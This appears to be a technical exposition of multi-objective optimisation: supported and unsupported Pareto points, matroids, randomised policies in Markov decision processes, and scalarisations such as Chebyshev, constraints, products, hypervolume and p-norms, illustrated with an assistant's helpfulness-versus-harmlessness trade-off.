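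Ehrgott used the connection between supported bases to bound their number. With two objectives and n elements, there are at most on the order of n² supported bases, provided that no two have the same scores. Each step along the frontier then replaces one element with another, and there are fewer than n² possible replacements. If bases can have the same scores, there can be many more supported bases. In a network where every pair of ten sites has a possible link and all the links have identical scores, there are 100 million spanning trees, all supported and all with the same pair of scores.

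Counting extreme supported points instead of bases avoids this problem. Bachtler and colleagues cite results from computational geometry that put the maximum number of these points on the order of n × r^(1/3), where n is the number of elements and r is the rank. Ignoring constant factors, this is 5,000 for 1,000 elements and a rank of 125, compared with a million for n².

### Finding every region of weights

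A sweep of the weights in steps of 0.2 would go from 0.4 to 0.6 and miss qr, the most balanced pair. It is safer to compute the weight-set decomposition, which divides the possible weights into regions by the extreme supported point they select. In the example, the regions are the intervals from 0 to 4/9, from 4/9 to 5/9 and from 5/9 to 1.

With two objectives, the usual method is dichotomic search. It takes two known points, finds the weights at which they tie, and checks whether any other basis does better there. The pairs pq and rs tie at equal weights with a total of 10.5, but the greedy algorithm finds qr with a total of 11. Next, pq and qr tie at a weight of 5/9. The algorithm finds nothing better there, so no corner lies between them. The same is true of qr and rs, which tie at 4/9, so the search is complete.

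Bachtler and colleagues propose an alternative to dichotomic search for matroids. Since the greedy algorithm depends only on the order of the elements' values, the chosen basis can change only at weights where two elements have equal values. With n elements, there are at most n(n − 1)/2 such weights. Their algorithm goes through these in order and updates the basis at each one. In theory, it is faster than dichotomic search for matroids in general. They warn that the comparison is less favourable for spanning trees, where dichotomic search can check for loops more quickly and so runs faster.

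*Multi-parametric matroids* (Hausbrandt and Ruzika, 2025) extends the idea to any fixed number of objectives. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and the weights at which two given elements tie form a straight line across it. These lines cut the triangle into cells, and the order of the elements is fixed within each cell. The algorithm runs greedy only once, in a single cell, and then moves from cell to neighbouring cell. Crossing a line reverses the order of just two elements, so a single check decides whether the second should replace the first. Finally, the algorithm merges neighbouring cells that give the same point.

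For spanning trees, this finds all the extreme supported points and their regions in time of order n^(2d − 2) × log v, where n is the number of links, d the number of objectives and v the number of sites. That improves on Seipp's 2013 algorithm by a factor almost proportional to n, mainly because Seipp's method computes a new tree from scratch in every cell. Each additional objective multiplies the bound by n², so with 1,000 links and three objectives it is of the order of a trillion steps. Even a complete map of the weights gives no information about unsupported points such as pr and qs.

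### Hard and easy cases

Deciding whether any basis meets a given target in every objective is much harder than maximising a weighted sum. Ehrgott proved that this problem is NP-complete even for uniform matroids, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general unless P = NP.

The proof starts from PARTITION, which is NP-complete. In the version that Ehrgott uses, the question is whether exactly m of the numbers on a list add up to W, which is half the total of the whole list. In the corresponding matroid problem, both scores are to be maximised. Each number x has the scores (x, K − x), where K is a constant larger than every number on the list, and the bases are all the choices of m numbers. If the chosen numbers add up to S, the basis scores (S, mK − S). The targets are W for the first objective and mK − W for the second. The first requires S to be at least W and the second requires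 it to be at most W, so a basis meets both targets only if S equals W. An algorithm that could always answer the matroid question quickly could therefore also solve PARTITION quickly.

The two scores of every basis add up to mK, so at equal weights all the bases tie and all of them are supported. The difficulty here therefore does not come from unsupported points. Greedy can return any of the bases, and the weighted sum does not help find the one that meets the targets.

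The construction depends on large numbers. If each element's two scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and a basis has 20 elements, each total lies between 0 and 200. There are then at most 201², or 40,401, different pairs of totals, however many bases there are. De Loera and colleagues cite work showing that algorithms can solve these problems in polynomial time when the number of objectives is fixed and the scores are small enough.

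A weighted sum can reach every trade-off when each element counts as only 0 or 1 in one objective, such as the number of chosen items that pass a safety check. The other objective can be arbitrary. Gorski, Klamroth and Sudhoff (2021) prove in *Biobjective Optimization Problems on Matroids with Binary Costs* that every Pareto optimal basis is supported in this case.

The reason is that each further improvement in the 0/1 objective worsens the other objective by at least as much as the one before, so the frontier never bends inwards. In one of their examples, a planner wants a cheap spanning tree with few red links. The cheapest trees with four, three, two and one red links cost 17, 22, 27 and 34, so removing the red links one at a time adds 5, 5 and then 7 to the cost. The tree that costs 22 lies on the straight line between its neighbours, so it is supported, but it minimises a weighted sum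 only when tied with them.

Gorski and colleagues also report Seipp's result that every Pareto optimal spanning tree is supported when there are two objectives and all costs are 0, 1 or 2. The result can fail if a value of 3 is also allowed. For example, if two sites have three possible links between them, with scores of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), the (1, 1) link is Pareto optimal but unsupported.

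Another approach is to maximise one objective and set limits on the others. In the example of the four changes, maximising helpfulness while requiring a harmlessness score of at least 7 selects pr. Greedy no longer works, however, because the limit can destroy the matroid structure, as the budget did with a, b and c. Grandoni, Ravi and colleagues (2014) note in *New approaches to multi-objective optimization* that even a single budget makes it NP-hard to find the best basis. For any fixed number of budgets and any chosen accuracy, they give polynomial-time algorithms that come that close to the best value. The answer may slightly exceed the budgets if it must be a basis, but stays within them if any allowed set will do.

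### Scores with diminishing returns

Adding up scores assumes that an element contributes the same amount whatever else is in the set, which is often untrue. If a team chooses test suites for a model by how many kinds of harmful behaviour they cover, a second suite that covers the same kinds as the first adds nothing. Scores like this have diminishing returns, meaning that an element adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller set inside it. Mathematicians call such scores submodular.

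The greedy algorithm can still choose, at each step, the element that adds the most to the current set, but it may miss the best answer. Suppose the team can choose only two suites. The first covers behaviours 1, 2, 4 and 5, the second covers 1, 2 and 3, and the third covers 4, 5 and 6. The greedy algorithm takes the first suite, because it covers the most, and then either of the others, for a total of five behaviours. The second and third suites together cover all six.

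Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score when the task is to choose k elements, the empty set scores zero and adding an element never lowers the score. At each step, adding all k elements of the best set would close the whole gap between greedy's score and the highest score. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those elements would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and greedy picks an element at least as good. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most a fraction (1 − 1/k)^k of the highest score, and this fraction is always below 1/e. When k = 2, the guarantee is 75%, and greedy reaches five sixths, or about 83%, in the example.

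For matroids in general, the greedy algorithm guarantees only half of the highest score. Suppose the team must take suite z and one of x and y, where x and z both cover behaviour 1 and y covers behaviour 2. Each suite covers one behaviour, so the algorithm may start with x. Adding z then contributes nothing, and the total is one behaviour instead of two.

These guarantees also hold for weighted sums, because a non-negative weighted sum of scores with diminishing returns also has diminishing returns. But they apply only to the weighted total, and the greedy algorithm may return a set that is not Pareto optimal. If each of the first three suites had the same coverage of two separate lists of behaviours, the greedy algorithm would score (5, 5) for any weights, although (6, 6) was available.

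## Randomised choices and policies

If the model may choose between A and C by coin toss, its expected scores are (5, 5), which dominate B's. More generally, if it chooses A with probability p and C otherwise, its expected scores are (10p, 10(1 − p)), which dominate B's when p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lotteries make the set of expected scores convex, whatever the options are. Tossing a coin, fair or biased, to choose between any two lotteries gives another lottery over the same options, and its expected scores lie on the straight line between those of the first two. For A, B and C, the expected scores fill the triangle with those three corners, and the Pareto frontier is the side from A to C.

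Randomising removes B from the frontier, so maximising a weighted sum can now find every point on the frontier, given suitable weights. It still can't find B. The highest weighted sum doesn't change, because a lottery's total is an average of its options' totals and can't exceed the largest of them.

The same thing happens to the pair of model changes pr, which scored (14, 7) and which the greedy method could never return. Choosing pq three times out of four and qr otherwise gives expected scores of (14, 7.25). The team would get the same scores if it could make a fraction of each change equal to the probability of choosing that change.

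### Decisions in sequence

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that makes one decision after another. It has a set of states and a set of actions. For each state and action, it specifies the probabilities of the next state and a reward. In a multi-objective Markov decision process, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) define it in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, each reward is a list with one number for each objective. A policy's scores are its expected total rewards,

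V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the lists of rewards at each step, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same circumstances, whereas a stochastic policy may randomise. A stationary policy looks only at the current state and ignores the time and the past.

One of the survey's examples is a mine where different policies yield different quantities of several minerals. The value of a day's output is the sum of the quantities weighted by that day's prices. If prices change too often to make a new plan each time, the owner needs a set of policies prepared in advance.

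A convex coverage set is a collection of policies that includes, for every choice of weights, at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. It leaves out any policy that is not best for some choice of weights. A Pareto coverage set suits someone who prefers more of each objective but might not rank policies by a weighted sum. It contains only Pareto optimal policies, and for every possible policy it includes one that dominates that policy or has the same scores.

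If the model must choose A, B or C outright, the convex coverage set is {A, C} and the Pareto coverage set is {A, B, C}. If lotteries are available, {A, C} is still a convex coverage set, but a Pareto coverage set must include all of the infinitely many lotteries between A and C.

### Why weighted sums and mixtures suffice

Fortunately, nobody has to list all those lotteries. For finitely many states and actions, Roijers and colleagues show that it is enough to find a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies. Mixtures of these policies then form a Pareto coverage set. The proof has three steps:

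1. Fix the weights. The weighted sum of the expected totals equals the expected total of the weighted rewards, so maximising it is an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward.
2. Every ordinary process of this kind has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. For any weights, therefore, no policy that randomises or remembers the past can beat the best deterministic stationary one.
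3. Plot the scores of the policies in the coverage set and join neighbouring points to form a surface. A policy above the surface would have a higher weighted sum than all of them for some weights, which step 2 rules out. A mixture on the surface dominates any policy below it.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves a closely related result using the expected discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. Each score is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. The achievable set is therefore a polytope too. As in Isermann's theorem on linear programs, strictly positive weights then reach every Pareto optimal policy, without exceptions like the two ends of the quarter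 circle.

The policies in a mixture have to be neighbours on the frontier. If B scored (6, 6), an even lottery between A and C would still give (5, 5), which B would dominate. The useful lotteries would be between A and B or between B and C. A mixture never needs more policies than there are objectives.

The timing of the randomisation also matters. In a simplified version of an example from Grand-Clément's notes, the agent can at each step either finish and receive a reward of 1 or wait and receive nothing, and γ is ½. If a fair coin tossed once at the start decides between finishing at once and waiting for ever, the expected score is ½. Tossing the coin at every step gives ⅔, because an agent that waits may still finish later. A stationary policy matches the single toss only if it finishes with probability ⅓ at each step. Both policies then have the same discounted frequencies (½ for finishing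 and 1 for waiting), so they have the same expected scores on any objective.

These results assume that an action has the same effects whichever objective is being scored. Grand-Clément also considers objectives that are scores in different possible worlds, where the same action can have different effects. In one of his examples, the first action ends the task in world 1 with a return of 1, and the second ends it in world 2 with a return of 4. In each world, the other action leaves the agent where it was, one step later, and γ is again ½. Tossing a fair coin at every step scores (⅔, 2⅔). Taking the second action, followed by the first if the task continues, scores (½, 4), while the opposite order scores (1, 2). Choosing the (½, 4) plan with probability ⅔ and the (1, 2) plan otherwise scores (⅔, 3⅓), which dominates the coin-tossing policy.

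The achievable set in such problems is still convex if policies can remember the past, but stationary policies may no longer reach the whole frontier. Maximising a weighted sum also becomes NP-hard, even with two worlds and equal weights.

### When the policy must be deterministic

Randomising is sometimes unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues see no reason to rule out stochastic policies in most applications, but consider it potentially inappropriate to decide a patient's treatment by tossing a coin. Grand-Clément notes that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to justify to practitioners.

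Without randomisation, weighted sums can again miss Pareto optimal policies. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show this with a bandit problem, in which the agent makes a single choice between several actions, known as arms. The four arms have the following rewards:

- a₁: (1, 0)
- a₂: (0.5, 0.5)
- a₃: (0.6, 0.2)
- a₄: (0.65, 0.3)

Arm a₄ dominates a₃, and the other three are Pareto optimal. With a weight of w on the first objective, a₁ totals w, a₂ totals 0.5 and a₄ totals 0.3 + 0.35w. Arm a₄ beats a₂ only if w is above 4/7, and beats a₁ only if w is below 6/13. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects a₄. If the agent could randomise, choosing a₁ with probability 0.35 and a₂ otherwise would give expected rewards of (0.675, 0.325), which are better than a₄'s on both objectives.

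When decisions repeat, an agent can get some of the benefit of a lottery by alternating between actions. Roijers and colleagues adapt White's 1982 example, which has a single state and three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the same action gives three deterministic stationary policies, none of which dominates another. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, always taking the third action yields (10, 10), while alternating between the first two yields about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating beats the third action on both objectives whenever γ is above 0.5. A Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies must therefore allow for policies that change over time.

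Roijers and colleagues conclude that a Pareto coverage set is necessary only when the planner needs several policies to choose from, the policies must be deterministic, and the chooser's preferences might not be a weighted sum. In their other cases that need several policies, a convex coverage set is enough, though its policies may have to be mixed if the preferences are not a weighted sum.

### Ties along the frontier

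Although every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum, weights can't always single out a particular point. The lotteries between A and C, such as those that score (5, 5), (7, 3) and (9, 1), all tie at equal weights, and any other weights select either A or C. The same happens with the splits of hours under constant returns.

The problem is general, because the frontier of a polytope consists of corners, edges and flat faces. For most weights, a single corner maximises the weighted sum. When the weights match the slope of an edge or face, all its points tie, and an optimiser that searches only for deterministic policies will then return one of the corners.

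Qiu and colleagues regard this as a lack of control. In their example, two arms have rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), so every lottery between them has two expected rewards that add up to 1. A user who states a preference through the weights can get one arm, the other arm or an arbitrary point in between. This is one reason they favour a non-linear scalarisation.

Another workaround is to use weighted sums only to find the corners and then set the probabilities directly. Someone who wants (7, 3) can find A and C this way and then choose A with probability 0.7. The weights don't determine the 0.7, so the chooser has to state some further preference to fix it.

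### Average scores and single outcomes

An even lottery between A and C gives the user full instructions half the time and a bare refusal the other half, so no single response scores (5, 5). Whether the lottery is better than B depends on whether the chooser cares about average scores or about each response.

Suppose the chooser judges a response by its weaker side, so its utility is the lower of its two scores. There are two ways to apply this utility to the lottery. The scalarised expected return averages the scores first and then takes the minimum, which gives the lottery 5, compared with 4 for B. The expected scalarised return takes the minimum for each response and then averages. A and C both have a minimum of 0, so the lottery gets 0 and B still gets 4.

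| Utility | How it is applied | B | Even lottery between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | To the expected scores | 4 | 5 |
| Minimum | To each response, then averaged | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | To the expected scores | 4 | 4.47 |
| Sum of square roots | To each response, then averaged | 4 | 3.16 |
| Weighted sum with equal weights | Either way | 4 | 5 |

A weighted sum gives a lottery the same value whether we average the outcomes before or after applying it, because the weighted sum of the averages is the average of the weighted sums. With a non-linear utility, the order can reverse the ranking of the options. If the utility is concave, as the minimum and the sum of square roots are, averaging first never gives a lottery a lower value than averaging last.

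The lottery's dominance over B also depends on how the graders spaced their marks. If they had reported the square roots of the scores, B would score (2, 2) and the lottery would have expected scores of about (1.58, 1.58), so B would dominate the lottery.

Applying the utility to expected scores makes sense when the same chooser faces many repetitions and a good result on one occasion makes up for a bad result on another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a daily journey with objectives such as low cost and short travel time. A traveller may want to balance these on average over a longer period or on every single journey. Alternating between an expensive taxi and a slow bus could achieve the first aim but not the second, which the guide says needs a different approach.

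Applying the utility to each outcome makes more sense when outcomes can't compensate for one another. A patient, for example, receives one treatment, not the average of two. In the fireworks example, refusing a technician doesn't offset giving full instructions to someone building a bomb. The lottery is also easy to exploit if the model makes a new draw for each request, since a user who asks five times has about a 97% chance of getting the instructions at least once. These are good reasons to judge each response separately here, even though the lottery has the better averages.

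When the chooser judges each response separately, randomising a single choice has no advantage. The lottery's value is the average of its responses' values, so it can't exceed the value of the best response. Maximising a weighted sum of the original scores still won't find B, so the chooser has to calculate the utility of each response and maximise that instead.

With a utility of this kind, an agent making a sequence of decisions can do better by remembering the past. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that reaches the same state with total rewards so far of either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can then add (4, 4) or (0, 5). The utility is again the minimum. If the two histories are equally likely, an agent that adds (0, 5) to the first and (4, 4) to the second ends with (5, 5) or (7, 7), for an average minimum of 6. An agent that ignores its history does best by always adding (4, 4), for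 an average minimum of 5.5.

If the utility applies to expected totals instead, memory gives no advantage in this example. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin gives expected totals of (6, 6), and so a minimum of 6, without using the history.

The problem is harder to solve when the policy depends on past rewards. Standard methods for Markov decision processes rely on a policy's value being the sum of the rewards at each step, which is no longer true when the utility is a minimum. Including the reward history in the state can restore the sum, but Roijers and colleagues warn that this may create too many states to solve the problem in practice.

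## Scalarisations that can reach every trade-off

Several other scalarisations can select B without randomising. The table applies five rules to the three responses, with equal weights where a rule uses them. A shortfall is how far a score falls below 10.

| Rule | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value for the larger weighted shortfall | 5 | 3 | 5 | B |
| Highest helpfulness, if harmlessness is at least 3 | Excluded | 4 | 0 | B |
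| Highest product of the two scores | 0 | 16 | 0 | B |
| Lowest sum of squared shortfalls | 100 | 72 | 100 | B |
| Highest harmlessness, with helpfulness as a tie-breaker | 0 | 4 | 10 | C |

A rule that chooses B here may still miss some Pareto optimal options in other problems, or return options that aren't Pareto optimal.

### The largest shortfall

Weighted Chebyshev scalarisation compares each option with an ideal point, which combines the best available score in each objective. Here that point is (10, 10), and the rule minimises

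max{w × (10 − helpfulness), (1 − w) × (10 − harmlessness)}.

B falls 6 points short in both objectives, while A and C each fall 10 points short in one. B scores best for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates a 1983 theorem by Choo and Atkins that an option is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it solves the Chebyshev problem for some weights. For a weakly Pareto optimal option, each weight can be set inversely proportional to the option's shortfall in that objective. Its weighted shortfalls are then all equal, so another option can have a lower maximum only by being strictly better in every objective. In the bandit example, no weighted sum selected arm a₄, which scored (0.65, 0.3). The ideal point is (1, 0.5), so the arm's shortfalls are 0.35 and 0.2, and Chebyshev weights of 4/11 and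 7/11 select it.

This recipe fails when a shortfall is zero, so both Lin and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues place the target slightly beyond the ideal point. With a target of (10.1, 10.1), the end point (10, 0) of the quarter circle has shortfalls of 0.1 and 10.1. Weights in the ratio 101 to 1 then select this point, which a weighted sum cannot do with strictly positive weights.

Chebyshev weights fix the ratio between the shortfalls, so they can single out a point on a straight frontier. The weights in a weighted sum fix a slope, so on such a frontier a weighted sum can only tie that point with its neighbours. For example, if lotteries between A and C are available, Chebyshev weights of 0.7 and 0.3 select (7, 3).

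The rule can return an option that is only weakly Pareto optimal. With a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness, the refusal C at (0, 10) and the insulting refusal D at (0, 7) both have a largest weighted shortfall of 3. D's lower harmlessness does not affect the maximum because its weighted shortfall on helpfulness is larger. A solution is certain to be Pareto optimal only if it is unique.

The augmented Chebyshev method breaks such ties by adding the total shortfall multiplied by a small number ρ. With ρ at 0.01, C's value is 3.1 and D's is 3.13, so C wins. According to *Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026), this version returns only properly efficient options and can reach all of them. But ρ must be small enough. At equal weights, B's value is 3 + 12ρ and A's is 5 + 10ρ, so B loses to A if ρ is above 1.

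### Optimising a maximum

Taking a maximum creates kinks, where the gradient jumps because a different shortfall becomes the largest. Gradient-based optimisers handle kinks badly. In Lin and colleagues' worst-case comparison for concave objectives, getting within ε of the best value takes on the order of 1/ε² steps for a function with kinks and 1/ε for a smooth one. For an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 steps versus 100, ignoring constant factors.

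The kinks disappear if the optimiser instead minimises a new variable t, subject to each weighted shortfall being at most t. This adds one constraint per objective. Neussel and Stein point out that if the objectives aren't concave, the new constraints can be nonconvex, which makes them harder for solvers to handle.

Lin and colleagues smooth the maximum instead. They minimise

μ × log(exp(s₁/μ) + exp(s₂/μ)),

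where s₁ and s₂ are the weighted shortfalls and μ controls the amount of smoothing. This exceeds the true maximum by at most μ × log 2, or μ × log m with m objectives. At equal weights and μ = 1, B's value is about 3.69, compared with 5.01 for A and C. At μ = 10, however, B's value is 9.93 and the other two have 9.74, so B loses. Heavy smoothing makes the formula behave like a weighted sum.

If all the weights are positive, the smoothed version always returns a Pareto optimal option. Lin and colleagues prove that it can also reach every Pareto optimal option when μ is small enough, under conditions that include a smooth frontier. Neussel and Stein consider the smoothness condition restrictive, because even linear problems typically have frontiers with kinks.

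Qiu and colleagues rewrite the largest weighted shortfall as a weighted average of the shortfalls, where an adversary chooses the weights to maximise that average. Their algorithm alternates between moving weight towards the objective that is furthest behind and improving the policy for the new weights. It mixes policies, so it works only when randomising is acceptable, and they leave the deterministic case open. On A, B and C, such a procedure would settle on the even lottery between A and C instead of B.

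All these guarantees apply only to the best solution overall. When the objectives aren't concave, a gradient method may stop at a point that no small change improves, even if much better points exist elsewhere. So a scalarisation that can reach every trade-off in theory may miss some in practice.

### Limits on the other objectives

The ε-constraint method maximises one objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. Maximising helpfulness selects A if the minimum for harmlessness is 0, B if it is above 0 and at most 4, and C if it is above 4 and at most 10. No option meets a minimum above 10.

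The method can reach every Pareto optimal option, because if the minimum scores are set at that option's own scores, any eligible option that scored higher on the remaining objective would dominate it. But the method may also return options that are only weakly Pareto optimal. With a minimum harmlessness of 5, C and D are both eligible and tie on helpfulness, so the software might return D. Maximising harmlessness among the tied options rules out D.

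A minimum is often easier to explain than a weight because it is in the same units as the score. But it adds a constraint, which can be nonconvex or can destroy the structure that made the original problem easy, as a budget constraint can in a matroid problem.

### How a multiplier turns a limit back into a weight

A common way to handle a limit is to remove it and charge a price for breaking it. With a minimum harmlessness of 3, the optimiser maximises

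helpfulness + λ × (harmlessness − 3),

where the price λ, which can't be negative, is called a Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, subtracting 3λ from every total doesn't affect the choice. The optimiser is therefore maximising a weighted sum with weights of 1 and λ, so it can never select B.

| λ | A | B | C | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
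| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

The highest total at each λ is an upper bound on the best helpfulness possible within the limit, because the λ term never lowers the total of a response that meets the limit. The lowest of these bounds is the dual value. Here it is 7, at λ = 1, where A and C tie. The most helpful response that meets the limit is B, at 4, so the duality gap is 3. Software that raises λ until the chosen response meets the limit would switch from A, which breaks the limit, to C, which has no helpfulness.

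A lottery that sends A 70% of the time and C otherwise has expected scores of (7, 3). It attains the dual value, which closes the gap, but meets the limit only on average, since most of its responses have a harmlessness score of 0.

In their work on image-space transformations, Neussel and Stein prove that a Pareto optimal option is supported, with zero weights allowed, exactly when this gap disappears for at least one choice of the objective to maximise, with the limits set at the option's own scores. With a minimum harmlessness of 4, B's own score, the dual value is 6 and B's helpfulness is 4, so the gap is 2. If B scored (6, 6) and the minimum were 6, any λ between 2/3 and 3/2 would give a highest total of 6, leaving no gap. These multipliers correspond to the helpfulness weights between 0.4 and 0.6 that would select B.

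This test works only if the limit equals the option's own score. If B scored (6, 6) but the minimum were 3, B would still be the best eligible response, with a helpfulness of 6. The dual value would be 8, which an even lottery between A and B attains.

Constraints and weighted sums can select the same options when the downward closure is convex and at least one option exceeds the limit. Under these conditions, the best attainable helpfulness falls at a constant or increasing rate as the limit tightens, and λ is that rate at the limit. On the quarter circle, a minimum harmlessness of 6 selects (8, 6), as does a multiplier of 0.75, which is equivalent to weights of 4/7 and 3/7. A minimum of 10 fails the second condition because no option exceeds it. Only the end point (0, 10) meets that minimum, and no finite multiplier selects that point.

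A limit also breaks ties that a multiplier leaves unresolved. For example, requiring an expected harmlessness of at least 3 selects (7, 3) from the tied lotteries between A and C.

### Strict priorities

Lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives by importance, maximises the most important one, and uses each later one only to break remaining ties. It selects C if harmlessness comes first and A if helpfulness does. The result is always Pareto optimal, because any option that dominated it would score higher on the first objective where they differ and be chosen instead.

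Lexicographic optimisation reaches very little of the frontier. Two objectives can be ranked in only two ways, so the method finds at most two points. Bachtler proves that a lexicographic optimum is always an extreme supported point, so no ranking of the objectives can select an unsupported point like B.

The method also never accepts a loss on a higher-priority objective for a gain on a lower one, however large the gain. If harmlessness comes first, a response scoring (9, 9.9) loses to the bare refusal at (0, 10). One remedy is to treat all harmlessness scores of 4 or more as equal. B and C then tie on harmlessness, and B wins on helpfulness. This has the same effect as setting a minimum of 4, if some response reaches it.

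The usual algorithm solves one optimisation problem per objective, and each adds a constraint that preserves the best values found so far.

### Products and hypervolume

The product of the scores favours balance, because a very low score in one objective pulls down the whole product. Weights enter as exponents, so the rule maximises

helpfulness^w × harmlessness^(1 − w).

If all the scores and exponents are positive, the option with the largest product is Pareto optimal, because any option that dominated it would have a larger product. This isn't guaranteed when scores are zero. If B weren't available, A, C and the insulting refusal D would all tie at 0.

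A weighted product can't reach every trade-off. Suppose three options score (10, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 10), and the weights are exponents that sum to 1. All three options are Pareto optimal, but the middle one always has a product of 2, while the larger of the other two products is at least √10, or about 3.16.

The position of zero on the grading scale also matters. Adding 10 to every score changes A, B and C to (20, 10), (14, 14) and (10, 20). Their products are 200, 196 and 200, so B loses. Adding the same amount to every score never changes which option has the highest weighted sum.

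Hypervolume extends the product to a set of options. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) defines the hypervolume of a set as the volume of the region between a fixed reference point and the scores in the set. With two objectives, each option covers a rectangle with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at its own scores. The hypervolume is the total area covered, with overlaps counted once. For a single option and a reference point of (0, 0), that area is the product of the option's two scores.

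Hypervolume is more useful for choosing several options to show a decision-maker. With a reference point of (−1, −1), A and B together cover an area of 31, as do B and C, but A and C cover only 21, so the best pair includes B. With a reference point of (−10, −10), A and C cover 300 and each other pair covers 256, so the best pair excludes B. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) also finds that the reference point determines which parts of the frontier the best set covers.

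If the set can include any number of options, B always adds area that A and C don't cover, as long as B is better than the reference point in both objectives. But a reference point of (0, 0) gives A and C no area, although both are Pareto optimal. *Worst-case complexity analysis of derivative-free methods for multi-objective optimization* (2025) warns of a similar problem when the reference point is exactly at the worst values found, and places the point further away. Options that are worse than the reference point in any objective don't count either. For instance, the algorithm in *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) finds only points that are at least as good as the reference point in every objective.

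Hypervolume also measures how well other methods cover a frontier. Lin and colleagues trained models to produce a design for any given weights on six synthetic problems and five engineering ones, then measured how much of the true frontier's hypervolume the designs missed. Their smoothed Chebyshev method missed the least on every problem except the design of a hatch cover, where the weighted sum did slightly better. For a rocket injector, the smoothed method missed 0.011, compared with 0.027 for the ordinary Chebyshev method and 0.142 for the weighted sum.

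### From the sum to the maximum

Weighted p-norms form a family with the weighted sum at one end and the Chebyshev method at the other. With an ideal point of (10, 10), they minimise

[w × (10 − helpfulness)^p + (1 − w) × (10 − harmlessness)^p]^(1/p).

At p = 1, this selects the same options as a weighted sum. As p grows, the larger shortfall matters more, and at equal weights the ranking approaches that of the Chebyshev method. B ranks above A and C at equal weights once p is above about 1.36. At p = 2, B ranks first for any w between 0.36 and 0.64.

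With positive weights, the p-norm always gives a properly efficient solution, so it avoids options like D. It also has no kinks if the objectives have none, and adds no constraints. White proved that, for a finite set of options, some finite p makes every Pareto optimal option reachable. According to Neussel and Stein's work on transformations, working out how large p must be can take as much computation as finding the frontier directly.

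### Changing the scale to restore support

Minimising a p-norm is the same as maximising a weighted sum after transforming each score. At p = 2, each transformed score is minus the squared shortfall, so A, B and C become (0, −100), (−36, −36) and (−100, 0). B now lies above the line from A to C, so it is supported. Similarly, maximising the product is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms.

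Applying a strictly increasing transformation to each objective, such as the square roots in the first example, leaves the Pareto optimal options unchanged, but it can change which of them are supported because it bends straight lines. Neussel and Stein prove that if the transformations are also concave, every supported option stays supported. A concave transformation compresses differences between high scores relative to differences between low ones, which favours balanced options such as B over extreme ones.

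Other transformations can make a supported option unsupported. If B scored (6, 6), squaring every score would turn the three responses into (100, 0), (36, 36) and (0, 100), and B would no longer be supported. Neussel and Stein show that, among smooth, strictly increasing transformations of the separate objectives, only the concave ones preserve supported options in every problem.

They then ask when a large enough p makes an unsupported option supported. Their work on transformations shows that this is possible for certain properly efficient options when linear constraints define a bounded set of options. Their work on weighted norms extends this to smooth nonlinear constraints. The option must satisfy some regularity conditions, including that no other option does at least as well in every objective and that any small change to the option worsens some objective roughly in proportion to the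 size of the change.

Some Pareto optimal options cannot be reached with any value of p. In one of Neussel and Stein's examples, the frontier consists of two straight pieces that meet at an inward-pointing corner. From that corner, giving up one point in either objective gains two points in the other. A smooth scalarisation has a single exchange rate between the objectives at any point, so at least one of these trades must count as an improvement. The Chebyshev method can select the corner because the maximum function it uses has a kink there.

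Options close to such a corner need ever larger values of p, so no single p works for the whole frontier. Neussel and Stein therefore settle for getting close. Suppose that the shortfalls lie between 0 and 1, and that the chooser cares only about options that are properly efficient with a given value of M, the limit on gain relative to loss. With m objectives and a tolerance of ε, it is enough that

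p > log(m) / log(1 + ε/M).

For each such option, some weights then give only solutions that score within ε of it on every objective. With two objectives, M = 10 and ε = 0.1, p must be about 70.

Powers this large can exceed the range of ordinary computer arithmetic. Neussel and Stein avoid this by applying an exponential transformation to the objectives and then using a standard machine learning technique to keep the numbers small. They tested the resulting method and the smoothed Chebyshev method on nine problems, with parameters from 50 to 1,000. A global solver handled every case, and the average run time varied by less than 10% across the parameter range. But none of the problems had more than three decision variables, so the tests are weak evidence of how much computation it takes to find the best solution in larger nonconvex problems.

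## When preferences are themselves a weighted sum

A weighted sum finds the point the chooser wants if the chooser's preferences are that same weighted sum. This is a strong condition, because fixed weights mean a constant exchange rate between objectives. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, a company would give up as much as 1.5 points of harmlessness for one more point of helpfulness. It would accept that trade with a harmlessness score of 9, and also with a score of 2, which would fall to 0.5. Most people want more in return for giving something up when they have little of it left.

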